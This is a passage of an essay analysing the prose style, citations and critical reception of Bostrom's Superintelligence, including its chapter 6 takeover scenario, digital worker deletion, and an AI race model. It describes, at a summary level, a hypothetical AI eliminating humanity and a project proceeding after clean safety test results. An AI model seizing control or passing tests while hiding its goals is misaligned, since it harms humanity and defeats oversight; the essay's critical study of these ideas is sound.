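Lawrence also thought that a machine with a single simple goal would not be superintelligent, because even the simplest human being balances many goals. Bostrom's gloss on intelligence on page 107 allows such a machine, since it doesn't treat the choice of goals as part of intelligence. His definition of superintelligence on page 22 is more open to the objection, because it requires superhuman performance in virtually all domains of interest, and judging what is worth doing is presumably one of them. Bostrom's best answer is on page 121, where he says that a machine might understand perfectly well what people meant and still not care. Lawrence's own definition of intelligence was roughly the use of information to make decisions that save energy, and he had to add "in pursuit of a given task" after readers called it loose.

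Defenders of the book can reply that a new field needs categories before it can have measurements. Brundage noted that AI researchers had no firm consensus on the nature of intelligence, and thought a tentative treatment appropriate at such an early stage. In the early nineteenth century, for example, the naval officer Francis Beaufort graded winds by how much sail a ship could carry in them, and sailors found his scale useful without measuring wind speed. Bostrom's list of superpowers similarly classifies systems by what they can do. This is a fair defence of the failure modes and the control methods, but not of the claims about speed, because a scale like Beaufort's can show that the wind is getting stronger but not that its speed has doubled.

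## Extreme scenarios told without alarm

Bostrom uses technical vocabulary even for events that most writers would write as horror. In *Superintelligence*, a machine wipes out humanity, trillions of conscious simulations die after experiments, and employers delete their staff at the end of the working day. He describes nearly all these events in the tone of a planning document, so the few places where he drops that tone stand out.

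### Extinction as a by-product

The takeover scenario in chapter 6 has four numbered and titled phases. Bostrom uses administrative language for the one in which humanity may die, calling it the "overt implementation phase". In a single sentence, he describes how the AI "eliminates the human species" and any automatic systems that might oppose it, presenting people and their machines as two kinds of obstacle. He puts the word "strike" in quotation marks, which suggests he found it a little too colourful.

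On page 97 Bostrom uses a term from ecology to describe how a machine so secure that it has no need to attack anyone could still kill us. "Our demise may instead result from the habitat destruction" that follows from its building work, he writes, and he lists what it might build, down to the "protruding cooling towers". People normally speak of habitat destruction when they are harming other species, so the term puts the reader in the position of an animal whose forest somebody is clearing. It is also fairly exact, because Bostrom is describing deaths that are a side effect of what the machine builds, and a word like "massacre" would imply that the machine bore people ill will.

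Elsewhere abstract nouns replace victims. On page 99 Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence without rivals or safeguards would probably end up "reconfiguring terrestrial resources into whatever structures maximize the realization of its goals". The sentence could cover the death of everyone on Earth, but it mentions no people. On the next page, much of the reachable universe "would be formatted", like a disk, to suit the machine. Bostrom writes abstractly because a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human can, so he has to reason without knowing its methods. But he could have left the methods vague and still mentioned the people.

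When Bostrom describes a concrete scenario, he says the details are "unknowable and intended for illustration only" and that any particular story sets at best a lower bound on how quickly the machine could achieve its goals. This is reasonable, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. It also protects his argument from criticism, because showing that one story would fail refutes only an example. Readers who find the story convincing may well remember it as the argument.

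Bostrom's deadpan asides are easy to miss. On page 116 he observes that people consist of useful resources "(such as conveniently located atoms)", a drier version of Yudkowsky's line about atoms. A paragraph earlier he writes, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The joke depends on his hedging, because after so many uses of "might" and "could" he is certain that people are physical resources. In his version of the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, the machine's new hardware includes the atoms of "whomever once cared about the answer".

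Bostrom's most theatrical joke comes on page 118, after he lists six reasons why a future project might ignore its last remaining critic. They include a good safety record, powerful industries, "safety rituals" that don't slow anyone down and, finally, a clean set of test results, which lets the project go ahead. Then he writes, "And so we boldly go—into the whirling knives." The knives are a surprise after such bureaucratic prose. In an online excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the same line ends "toward our doom", which means the same thing but loses the effect because readers of such a passage already expect doom.

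### Simulated minds and disposable workers

Bostrom uses stronger moral language about simulated minds. He writes that an AI might create trillions of conscious simulations to study psychology, and that once "their informational usefulness has been exhausted, they might be destroyed", much as scientists routinely sacrifice lab rats. He says the outcome might be "equivalent to genocide and thus extremely morally problematic". After "genocide", the word "problematic" is an absurd anticlimax. It may be a joke, or Bostrom may just have a philosopher's habit of calling many things problematic. In the next sentence he adds that the victims might outnumber those of any genocide in history by orders of magnitude, and in the next paragraph he says he is not claiming that such simulations are always wrong.

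The word "victims" is part of Bostrom's argument here. Readers already accept that human extinction is bad, but, as he points out, people normally assume that what happens inside a computer matters morally only through its effects outside. He has to show that a simulation could be a victim before readers can feel sorry for it, and if he had written a lament, he would have assumed this instead of arguing for it.

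Chapter 11 imagines a future in which no single machine takes control and cheaply copied digital minds compete with people for work. Bostrom begins with horses, which he describes as if they were unemployed workers. The United States had about 26 million of them in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Many of the rest were made into dog food, bone meal, leather and glue, because they "had no alternative employment through which to earn their keep". (The number later recovered to nearly 10 million, as richer Americans took up riding.) A few pages later he describes digital workers as if they were livestock. Employers "periodically cull their herds" and use the best trainees "like studs", as templates for millions of copies.

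Under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death", Bostrom argues that legal freedom would make little difference to machine workers. Because copying them would be so cheap, wages would fall until they just covered a worker's upkeep. A free worker would spend the whole wage on upkeep and an owner would spend the same on a slave, so neither worker would have anything left over. If a law raised wages, investors could copy workers who were willing to hand back the surplus.

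Bostrom treats death as another matter of cost, and he means it literally when he writes, "Life thus becomes cheap." Running a tired mind through a night's sleep uses computing time, so it might be cheaper to delete the worker in the evening and start a rested copy in the morning. The copy would remember nothing of the previous day, but a shop assistant might need to retain new information for only twenty minutes.

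The typical worker in this economy wakes with memories of a pleasant holiday and is "not overly troubled by thoughts of his imminent death". Those with "death neuroses or other hang-ups" would be less productive, so nobody would have selected them. For several pages Bostrom writes much as a manager might, with words like "hang-ups", and leaves it to the reader to object.

On page 170 Bostrom tells readers not to project their own feelings onto the imaginary worker, but on page 171 he puts the reader in the worker's place. You are running on a steep treadmill with your heart pounding. A timer, exact to the second, shows more than 49 years until you can rest, and the rest "will also be your death". You wish that you had never existed. The exact timer is typical of his dry style, though addressing the reader as "you" is unusual for him. He adds at once that he isn't claiming the worker's life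 would be like this, only that nobody knows it wouldn't. In the same paragraph he imagines emulations working happily in mountaintop palaces, free of draughts and buzzing insects. Two pages later he uses the phrase "A Disneyland without children" for a rich and ingenious society in which nothing is conscious.

### From stars to teardrops

In Box 7, on pages 101 to 103, Bostrom estimates how many lives are at stake if humanity's descendants can settle the reachable universe.

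1. **Stars.** Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range. At 99 per cent of the speed of light they could reach about 2 × 10^20.
2. **Lives on planets.** Suppose one star in ten has a habitable planet, which supports a billion people for a billion years, each living for a century. That is 10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2, or 10^16 lives per planet, and around 10^35 in all. Building artificial habitats in space could raise the total to perhaps 10^43.
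3. **Computing power.** If people instead surrounded a star with solar collectors and used the energy for computing, they could perform about 10^47 operations per second. For all the stars together, the figure is about 10^67.
4. **Time.** A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is 10^85 operations.
5. **Digital lives.** Running one emulated human brain takes about 10^18 operations per second, or some 10^27 for a century of experience. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

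Bostrom describes the last figure as a minimum, since better computers might do more with the same energy. But it assumes the faster probes. At half the speed of light the total would be about 3 per cent as large, though this hardly matters for a number of this size. A much bigger assumption comes between steps 2 and 3, where he counts digital minds as well as biological ones, "as we should". Including them multiplies the total by 10^15, and he does not defend the choice in the box.

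Until this point the box reads like an engineering estimate. Bostrom remarks that some readers may not see why 10^85 operations are "a big deal". He then writes out the number of lives in full, a 1 followed by 58 zeros, and asks readers to imagine all the happiness in one life as a single teardrop of joy. The tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia". This figure is conservative, since with a tear of a hundredth of a millilitre they would last more than twenty times as long. Bostrom now calls the "lives" in his calculation "souls", and he ends, "It is really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy."

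Nobody can picture 10^58 of anything, so Bostrom's teardrop image conveys a feeling that the number cannot. The image also relies on his unproven suppositions that the emulated people are happy and that no extraterrestrial civilisation has a claim to the same stars.

*Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* complains that people have "tendentiously misread" the passage as "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger promises so large a reward for your wallet that handing it over seems worthwhile even if the offer is almost certainly false. With 10^58 lives at stake, an action that improved the odds by one part in 10^30 would save 10^28 lives on average, which could justify nearly anything. The post is right that Bostrom doesn't make this argument in the box, where he gives no probability and asks for no particular sacrifice. But he does write that these lives hang "in the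 balance", and readers can do the multiplication themselves. Khatchadourian mentions that Bostrom had written a dialogue about the puzzle, between Pascal and a mugger from another dimension.

### The sparrows and the bomb

Bostrom drops the level tone most openly at the beginning and end of the book. The book opens, before the preface, with "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows", in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise an owl to help with the nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning how to tame owls first. The elder, Pastus, replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the flock flies off to look for one. Two or three birds stay behind to work on taming, but they have no owl to practise on, and they dread the others' return.

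Bostrom tells the story in mock-antique English, with "Quoth he" and a "Pavilion of Unlimited Grain in yonder backyard", but includes one term from the main text, "the control problem". He mocks his own side before others can by making Scronkfinkle one-eyed and fretful. He also leaves out the ending, which serves as a hedge. He dedicates the book to "Scronkfinkle and his followers", so even readers who miss the point of the story, as some did, can tell which bird he agrees with.

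On page 259, Bostrom describes children playing with a bomb. If they hold it to an ear, they can hear "a faint ticking sound". No grown-up is in sight, and running away is useless because the blast would bring down the sky. Within three short paragraphs, he moves from the bomb to how readers should feel. Exhilaration would be out of place, he writes, and "Consternation and fear would be closer to the mark", but the best attitude is "a bitter determination to be as competent as we can", as if before a difficult exam.

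The next page begins, "This is not a prescription of fanaticism." Bostrom needed to say so because a reader who took the image of children with a bomb literally might feel entitled to do almost anything to get the bomb away from them. He gives two reasons for restraint: the explosion may be decades away, and part of the task is to keep one's common sense and "good-humored decency". These are good reasons for staying calm, but they are much harder to remember than the image of the bomb.

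The emotional passages at the start and end of the book can strengthen the dry chapters between them. The opening fable gives readers a simple plot to remember through chapters of definitions, and it casts the worriers as the sensible ones from the start. The bomb image comes after some 250 pages of restrained prose, so Bostrom's alarm can seem like a finding, although he offers no new evidence on page 259. The image also works well outside the book, and Khatchadourian quoted it in the second paragraph of his profile.

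Bostrom told Fitch that his "attempts at poetic wording" perhaps came from wanting people to lift their gaze from the soil in front of them to the horizon or the stars. This explanation fits the image of the teardrops better than that of the bomb. He told Khatchadourian that he had never liked stories built on "wow" ideas, which he compared to films that depend on "stunts and explosions". He cared about whether there was a good enough reason to change one's beliefs. But he had once written a fable himself, arguing for medically engineered immortality with a story about a kingdom terrorised by a dragon.

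He gave storytelling much more room in his next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), about what people would do with their lives if superintelligence turned out well. The book combines a week of lectures by a fictional Bostrom, a few characters' discussions of them, and a long fable about a fox. In the lectures, Bostrom still defines and classifies outlandish possibilities and treats them as routine. But the playful writing he mostly kept to the edges of *Superintelligence* runs through the whole book.

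### Too little feeling or too much

One objection to the flat passages is that they dull the moral response they ought to provoke. Simeone (2022) nearly makes this objection in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, a close reading of Bostrom alongside the philosopher Luciano Floridi. She suggests that Bostrom's focus on avoiding harm may lead to "somewhat impersonal calculations". Her example is his advice in chapter 15 to work on problems where a little extra effort helps a lot. He writes that world peace would be highly desirable, but that a few more people working on it would probably make little difference.

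Bostrom could reply that caring more about peace would not change that estimate. A calm description also lets readers check each step of an argument, which is harder when they are recoiling from it. Simeone worked from the texts, so she can show what reactions the wording encourages but not what readers felt. The objection is strongest against chapter 11. *A Modest Proposal* uses much the same reasonable voice to recommend eating Irish infants, but Jonathan Swift expected readers to notice that something was wrong with the speaker. Bostrom describes the daily deletion of workers for pages without giving readers any sign that something is wrong. The treadmill passage suggests that he too found the level tone inadequate there.

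A story told in flat wording can still be dramatic. Simeone found the takeover scenario spectacular because its violence is sudden, visible and total, even though Bostrom tried to distance it from films about robots. She drew on the environmental writer Rob Nixon, who contrasted spectacular violence with "slow violence", meaning harm so gradual that few people notice it, and argued that the media neglect the slow kind.

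The opposite objection starts from this kind of drama. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) extend the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma from leaders to dangers. They compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more concern than the equally endangered sandy blind mole-rat. The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern for one danger leaves less for others. Agar and Vilaça fear that people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about climate change. They distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about the danger, from extrinsic ones, such as a gripping film.

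Agar and Vilaça's distinction is useful, but it cannot show that people worry too much about superintelligence. To show that, they would need some idea of how likely the danger is, and they say they offer no such analysis. They compare excessive worry to buying kidnapping insurance for a holiday in a place with no history of terrorism. That insurance seems excessive because the traveller knows the place's history, but people disagree about how large the risk from superintelligence is. Agar and Vilaça also give no evidence that worry about AI has reduced worry about the climate. They say Bostrom relies heavily on the mere logical possibility of superintelligence, which is unfair because he argues from evolution and the human brain.

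They trace the charisma to the *Terminator* films and their murderous computer network, Skynet, rather than to Bostrom's prose. Bostrom disliked the association as much as they do. In a 2015 afterword, which Simeone quotes, he complained that "those inane Terminator pictures are taking a toll". But his dry style did not stop some readers from connecting the book with the films. In September 2014 a post on MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, introduced the book as offering detailed arguments in support of "your fears of Skynet". It linked to an excerpt in *Slate* titled "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", nearly the opposite of Bostrom's advice about bitter determination and good humour.

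The sparrows and the bomb are extrinsic causes of worry in Agar and Vilaça's sense, because they add feeling without evidence, but that does not make them misleading. Agar and Vilaça allow that a film can help if people had been worrying too little, and Bostrom thought that in 2014 hardly anyone was worrying enough.

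## Notes, citations and the charge of borrowed authority

*Superintelligence* is academic in its format as well as its tone. The main text ends on page 260, followed by endnotes up to page 304 and a bibliography up to page 324, so notes and references take up about a fifth of the pages before the index. The book has more than 540 notes, as well as 13 boxes, 13 tables and 14 figures. Critics have complained that academic format of this kind gives speculation more authority than the evidence justifies.

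### Where the support is

Bostrom uses boxes for material that would interrupt the main text, such as the mathematics of an ideal reasoner or the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Box 13 models a race between teams to build superintelligence. Effort a team puts into safety takes away from its speed, and the team with the best performance wins. In an invented example, two teams both have an ability of 5. One puts 0.5 into safety and the other 0.4, so the second wins by 4.6 to 4.5. The first then cuts its safety effort to 0.3, and the teams keep undercutting each other until neither puts any effort into safety. In the full model, the danger falls as differences in ability matter more. It rises as more teams join and as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities.

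Few people would have guessed the result about information without the model. But Bostrom introduces it by writing that "the models are unequivocal", and he plots the level of risk on graphs with numbered axes. A hasty reader could mistake the curves for measurements, when they show only what follows from the assumptions. The figures that plot data, on world output, supercomputer speeds and researchers' expectations, are all in the first two chapters. From chapter 4 onwards the figures are models, diagrams and illustrations.

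The notes thin out in the same direction, as a count for five of the chapters shows.

| Chapter | Subject | Pages | Notes | Notes per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economic history, AI so far, forecasts | 21 | 84 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Paths to superintelligence | 30 | 83 | 2.8 |
| 4 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 7 | What a superintelligence would want | 10 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 8 | Whether catastrophe is the default | 12 | 10 | 0.8 |

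The references naturally thin out somewhat by chapter 8, because scientists have published a great deal about the genetics of IQ but nothing about the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. Bostrom is also drawing on his own earlier chapters by then, which needs no new references. Still, chapter 8, which has the most alarming conclusion, has the fewest notes per page of the first fourteen chapters. Of its ten notes, four cite no publication and two cite Bostrom's own papers. After hundreds of references in the earlier chapters, readers may not notice how few chapter 8 has.

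### What the notes contain

In the preface, Bostrom tells readers who want more detail that they will find plenty in the endnotes. The note to that sentence reads, "Not all endnotes contain useful information, however." The next, attached to his admission that many of his points are probably wrong, reads, "I don't know which ones." The joke has some logic, since an author who knew which points were wrong would have removed them. A later note describes the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock, and adds that one can observe the same thing in some academics after they get tenure. These notes make it harder to be overawed by the rest, but only for readers who look them up.

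Many of the notes are useful. On page 2 Bostrom writes that the world economy now grows every ninety minutes by as much as it once grew in two centuries, namely enough to keep another million people alive. The note shows the calculation:

1. A subsistence income is about $400 a year, so a million people need $400 million.
2. World output is about $60 trillion and grows by 4 per cent a year, or $2.4 trillion.
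3. The first sum is one six-thousandth of the second, and one six-thousandth of a year is just under ninety minutes.

He calls this an order-of-magnitude approximation. A sceptic can change any of the inputs and see what happens to the answer.

Other notes weaken the claims they belong to. A table in Chapter 1 combines four polls on when AI researchers expect machines to reach human level. According to the note, 170 of the 549 people approached answered, or 31 per cent. In one poll, of a Greek professional association, only 26 of 250 replied. The largest group of answers, 72, came from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants presumably attended because they took the idea seriously. Readers who skip the note could mistake the opinion of some interested people for that of a profession.

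Bostrom qualifies his argument in several notes. He writes that experts' forecasts are unreliable in many fields and that forecasters tend to be overconfident, but that refusing to give probabilities would only hide the problem. He says that economists' attempts to model an intelligence explosion are better as a source of concepts than of "authoritative forecasts". Another note qualifies the 18-month doubling time in his model of the explosion. The figure comes from the computer-chip industry, which he concedes kept up its pace only by spending more and hiring more people. He thinks advances in software may make up the difference. This caveat would have helped general readers more if it had appeared beside the model.

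Bostrom also answers some famous sceptics in a note. He argues that John Searle was writing about the nature of minds, not about what machines could do, and that Roger Penrose denied only that a classical computer could do everything a human mathematician can. He adds that it is "surprisingly hard" to think of any significant thinker who has denied that superintelligence, in his sense, is possible. The distinctions are fair, but he is counting silence as support, since most thinkers had never considered the question.

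### Respectable ancestors

Several notes to chapter 1 connect the idea to eminent earlier thinkers. Bostrom quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity". In another note he names people who worried early about intelligent machines. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. By 1970 I. J. Good was calling for an association to deal with the dangers, and by 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had written about many of the main worries.

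These ancestors change where the claim seems to come from. On Yudkowsky's website it looks like the idea of a gifted amateur, but in Bostrom's notes it looks like a neglected worry of great mathematicians. Both histories are partly true. Wiener counts as an independent voice, because his warning is very close to Bostrom's control problem and he wrote it before the singularitarians existed. Von Neumann is a weaker ancestor, because in Ulam's account he was talking about accelerating technology in general, which Bostrom says on page 1 is not his own subject. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba adds in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a critical survey of AI speculation, that von Neumann considered the idea of runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected it. Wiener and Good had no more experience of superintelligent machines than Yudkowsky did, so citing them shows that serious people found the worry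 reasonable, but not how likely the danger is.

Yudkowsky named the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe in 2001. Bostrom's note on it attributes the suggestion to Minsky, citing a leading AI textbook. Minsky may well have thought of it first, in which case the credit is correct. But no note to the chapter credits Yudkowsky with the name, and a reader who follows the reference will find a famous professor rather than the Singularity Institute.

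### Credit to Yudkowsky and his institute

Elsewhere, Bostrom often credits Yudkowsky. In Box 6, on page 98, he attributes a takeover scenario to him. In the notes he credits him with the term "seed AI", an example about unreliable tests and the proposal that a machine should pursue humanity's extrapolated wishes. He also cites papers by Muehlhauser, Salamon and others at the institute, and more than once credits Carl Shulman, who had written for it, with an idea or a term. In the acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks sixty people for discussions, including Yudkowsky, Daniel Dennett, Derek Parfit and Garry Kasparov.

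Bostrom did not conceal his connection to Yudkowsky outside the book either. His website lists a chapter on the ethics of AI that he and Yudkowsky wrote for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2014, the same year as *Superintelligence*.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build machines with human-level intelligence, thought Bostrom owed Yudkowsky much more than terms and examples. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to have put forward all the big ideas in Bostrom's book earlier, in blog posts and mailing-list messages. He admitted that this was not quite fair to Bostrom, who had contributed many detailed ideas of his own. It is also a little unfair to others, such as the researcher Stephen Omohundro, whose work was the main source of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom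 calls Omohundro's two papers "pioneering" and writes that "the underlying idea is the same", but he does this in the eighth note to chapter 7.

Bostrom therefore does show where his ideas came from, but mostly in the notes, where a reader will see it within a few pages. Someone who reads only the main text will learn that Yudkowsky supplied a scenario and some good lines, but could easily miss how much of the framework came from him and Omohundro. Academic convention explains a lot of this, because academics normally credit their sources in notes. The convention works well for specialists, who read notes to find out where ideas came from, but less well for a book also sold to the general public.

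### The charge

Goertzel made the charge of borrowed authority more carefully than most. He wrote that Bostrom presented the danger "more rigorously and soberly" than anyone at Yudkowsky's institute had, but that his arguments were no stronger than theirs. He called the book a polemic that avoids extreme language and gives an "impression of great care and balance". As evidence, he noted that Bostrom asks in Chapter 8 whether the default outcome is doom but has no chapter asking whether it is utopia, which Goertzel thought one could argue for just as well. The table of contents confirms the omission, but this shows only that Bostrom chose to write about danger, as the book's cover states. Goertzel's case would be stronger if he had made the argument for utopia himself.

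In a lecture at Gresham College, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) compared the book to science fiction and objected that Bostrom had no machine to show. He contrasted Bostrom with Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA and then warned people about it. Wilks said of Weizenbaum that "at least he built it first". Building a system does teach a person what it can do. But if the danger lies in switching the machine on, the warning would come too late if only its builders were allowed to give it.

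An essay of 2020 in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs turns the charge into a claim about politics. Its author credits Ray Kurzweil with popularising superintelligent machines and Bostrom with "legitimizing the idea of an intelligence explosion" as a real threat, when it had previously belonged to science fiction and occasional speculation. The case rests on four premises:

- There is very little evidence that such an explosion will happen.
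- Bostrom's charts, parables and qualifiers made the idea respectable and protected him from criticism.
- Rich and famous people took it up.
- Their attention to an imaginary danger drew attention away from real ones, such as surveillance and racial bias in search results.

The essay supports its third premise well, with a long list of endorsements, research institutes and donations, but it offers less evidence for the others. The list shows that the idea became respectable, but not that Bostrom's charts or qualifiers made it so, since the fame of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking could also have helped. The essay includes no evidence that people who worried about superintelligence would otherwise have worried about search results. For the first premise, it relies partly on authority, citing the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as thinking the issue of minimal concern. Bengio has since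 become one of the best-known scientists warning about it, which shows that relying on authority is risky for critics too.

Grba writes of a "veneer of scientific rigor and rationality" in existential risk studies, the field Bostrom helped to found, and argues that it serves the business interests of technology companies. He argues that nobody can say how far a machine is from human level because nobody has a precise definition of intelligence. He adds that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters cannot check their methods against past cases. He also thinks nobody knows whether computers can reproduce human intelligence at all. His evidence includes the field's funding, its narrow social make-up and the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent supporter of the related effective altruism movement.

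Grba's point about unique events is good, though it counts equally against people who are confident that nothing will go wrong. His account of *Superintelligence* is less reliable. He says Bostrom does not explain how superintelligence would emerge, but Bostrom spends thirty pages in chapter 2 on five ways it might. He also says Bostrom assumes that machines will seek to dominate because evolution made animals do so. Bostrom argues instead that a machine would seek resources as a means to whatever goal its makers gave it, and in a note he rejects the word "drive" for this because it suggests human psychology. The funding and the fraud may be reasons to distrust some of the people who used the idea, but we cannot judge from them whether an argument published in 2014 was sound. Grba also supports many of his own judgements by citing other critics who share them, so a sceptic could accuse him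 of borrowing authority too.

Caitlin Kirby studied the same authority as rhetoric in *Expertise, Ethos, and Ethics* (Kirby 2019), a communication thesis at Wake Forest University that compares Bostrom with Musk. She starts from the premise that people facing technical decisions rely on experts to translate for them, and that experts have to build "ethos", the credibility that comes from a speaker's character and standing. She classes both men's appeals as prophetic rhetoric. In her account, Bostrom demonstrates technical knowledge before working in his ethical points and main argument, which fits the concentration of notes in the opening chapters of his book. She finds that Musk relies on celebrity and on arguments that leave a premise for the audience to fill in. Kirby judged that Bostrom did not connect very well with lay audiences and that Musk's method worked better.

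If she is right, academic authority mattered less to the public than critics who make the charge assume. But her abstract describes an analysis of the two men's techniques and mentions no measurement of audience response, so her verdict on effectiveness is a critic's judgement. Scholars in this area now commonly use her word "prophetic". Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, write of "a new breed of prophets" in the AI industry. The label describes a social role, which people can fill whether or not their forecasts are good.

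### What the notes can support

Bostrom's defenders can object to the word "veneer" because many of these notes show what his claims are based on. Only the note on the polls, for example, reveals that the table of forecasts draws on answers from 170 people. Bostrom also plainly disclaims certainty in the preface. And a prestigious publisher doesn't affect whether an argument is sound, so if Yudkowsky's premises were sound on a mailing list, they were still sound when Oxford published them.

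The charge is partly right, because references can establish what an argument starts from but do much less to support the steps that follow. If a conclusion needs five independent premises, of which four are well documented and each 95 per cent likely, while the fifth rests on informal reasoning and is 30 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is about 24 per cent. Doubling the number of notes and raising each of the first four to 99 per cent would make the book look far better supported, but would raise that chance only to about 29 per cent. The argument of *Superintelligence* depends mainly on premises like the fifth, such as the claims that one project will outrun the rest and that a machine's goals will probably go wrong.

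A reader should also consider how many independent judgements the references represent. Three successive notes to chapter 13 each cite one paper, and all three papers are by Bostrom. Many other notes cite Sandberg, Shulman, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, who knew him and appear in his acknowledgments. He had little choice in 2014, because few other people had written about these questions in any detail, and a reader can learn a lot from following the references. But ten citations to friends who have discussed a problem for years are much weaker evidence than ten to strangers, and a reader can't tell which are which from notes that give only an author and date.

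## Whether the style was chosen in order to persuade

Critics who say Bostrom borrowed the authority of academic prose sometimes imply that he did it on purpose. That accusation combines three claims, each needing a different kind of evidence.

- **Effect:** the prose persuaded people. The best test would give similar readers the same argument in different registers and compare what they believed afterwards. Readers' own accounts of what convinced them are weaker evidence.
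- **Foresight:** Bostrom expected it to persuade people. The evidence has to show what he knew before the book came out, so remarks from 2014 or earlier count for more than later interviews.
- **Motive:** he wrote that way because it would persuade people. The evidence has to show that he would otherwise have written differently. A livelier draft that he abandoned would help, or a letter to his editor about winning over sceptics.

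Even if Bostrom knew that an academic style would make *Superintelligence* more persuasive, he may have chosen it only because it helped him set out the argument clearly. To show that he chose it to persuade, someone would have to find that it did nothing to make the argument clearer.

### The 2011 draft

People who knew Bostrom's work well were discussing this kind of choice three years before his book appeared. In February 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently left a job in IT and would be running the Singularity Institute by the end of the year, began posting a draft book on LessWrong and asked for criticism. He called it *Ethics and Superintelligence*. He said it was not for a mainstream audience and that its "style is that of contemporary Anglophone philosophy", his term for analytic philosophy. Yet he called the first chapter "The technological singularity is coming soon", a title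 that would have suited Yudkowsky's website in the 1990s. ("Soon" turned out to mean within 200 years.)

Muehlhauser opened his draft with the Wright brothers and the Moon landing. In the third paragraph he wrote that humanity might go extinct if philosophers did not solve certain problems within two centuries, and in the fourth he explained that a self-improving AI would be the cause. One reader, trying to read it as a newcomer would, gave up at that point. The reader wrote that someone who makes an outrageous-sounding claim has only a moment to show how it could be true before people dismiss it as "ridiculous nonsense". The reader wanted Muehlhauser to explain first, in plain words, why machines might start improving themselves, then why much cleverer machines could decide the fate of the planet, and only then what philosophy had to do with it. Muehlhauser replied that the opening was his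 abstract, and that academic writing differs from popular writing. The reader thought that bold claims about extinction and utopia were even more out of place in academic writing.

Muehlhauser said he would keep the style. He wrote that openings like his were common in philosophy because "the quickest route to tenure" is to make bold claims and then defend them ingeniously. He gave four examples. David Lewis begins *On the Plurality of Worlds* by saying that our world is only one of many. Neil Sinhababu begins a paper by arguing that, if Lewis is right, people in different possible worlds can fall in love. Peter Klein asks readers to accept that chains of reasons never end, and Steven Maitzen turns one of St Anselm's arguments into a case for atheism. Muehlhauser added that academics have hundreds of papers to read and want to know at once whether one is relevant.

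His examples show that analytic philosophers can be bold, but they don't answer the objection. Lewis doesn't ask his readers to do anything about the other worlds, and they can enjoy his argument without believing it, whereas Muehlhauser wanted readers to believe that they might be in danger. Lewis's readers were also used to strange theses and expected a long defence, while most newcomers to AI risk had met the idea only in films. Another reader summed up the threat in the fourth paragraph as "Skynet".

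Muehlhauser had hedged his claim about extinction, writing that the failure "may lead to" it and allowing two centuries, but the reader still found the claim extreme. The hedge did little good because he had not yet given any reasons.

In practice Muehlhauser gave way. He began his revised version with things computers had already done, such as beating Garry Kasparov at chess and finding a more elegant proof of a theorem than Russell and Whitehead's. He then reported what "many experts think", wrote that Good had "speculated" about an intelligence explosion, and mentioned extinction only after the words "if such a scenario is at all plausible". Some readers still objected. One said that a passage in which the machine takes control of the internet sounded like science fiction, but that toning it down "would be a bit dishonest". The same reader didn't know how anyone could discuss such risks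 "without sounding like a loon". Another complained that all the citations gave off "the vibe of bibliography padding".

Bostrom's preface roughly follows the order the first reader had asked for. He starts with the human brain and what it lets people do that other animals cannot, then imagines machines with better brains. There is no sign that he got this order from LessWrong, and a good writer could easily arrive at it alone.

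### Arguments about journals

By mid-April 2011 Muehlhauser had also posted one case for publishing in mainstream journals and one against, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute). In June 2012 Alyssa Vance, another LessWrong writer, argued that papers were a bad forum for discussing Friendly AI. Muehlhauser replied point by point in *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*.

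| Who | Benefits of academic papers | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser in favour, 2011 | More credibility with donors; views that look "less cult-like"; fewer basic questions to answer; help and criticism from outsiders | A "godawful slog" through the literature |
| Muehlhauser against, 2011 | None listed | Less attention than articles on websites; time, money and expertise; journals' dislike of novelty; an easier alternative in working with established academics |
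| Vance, 2012 | Prestige, but only in a narrow group | Long delays; few readers; no access outside universities; pressure to conform |
| Muehlhauser's reply, 2012 | Attention from busy people who read only peer-reviewed work; less need to explain things in person; prestige; proof of serious research; clearer writing | Some useless revisions |

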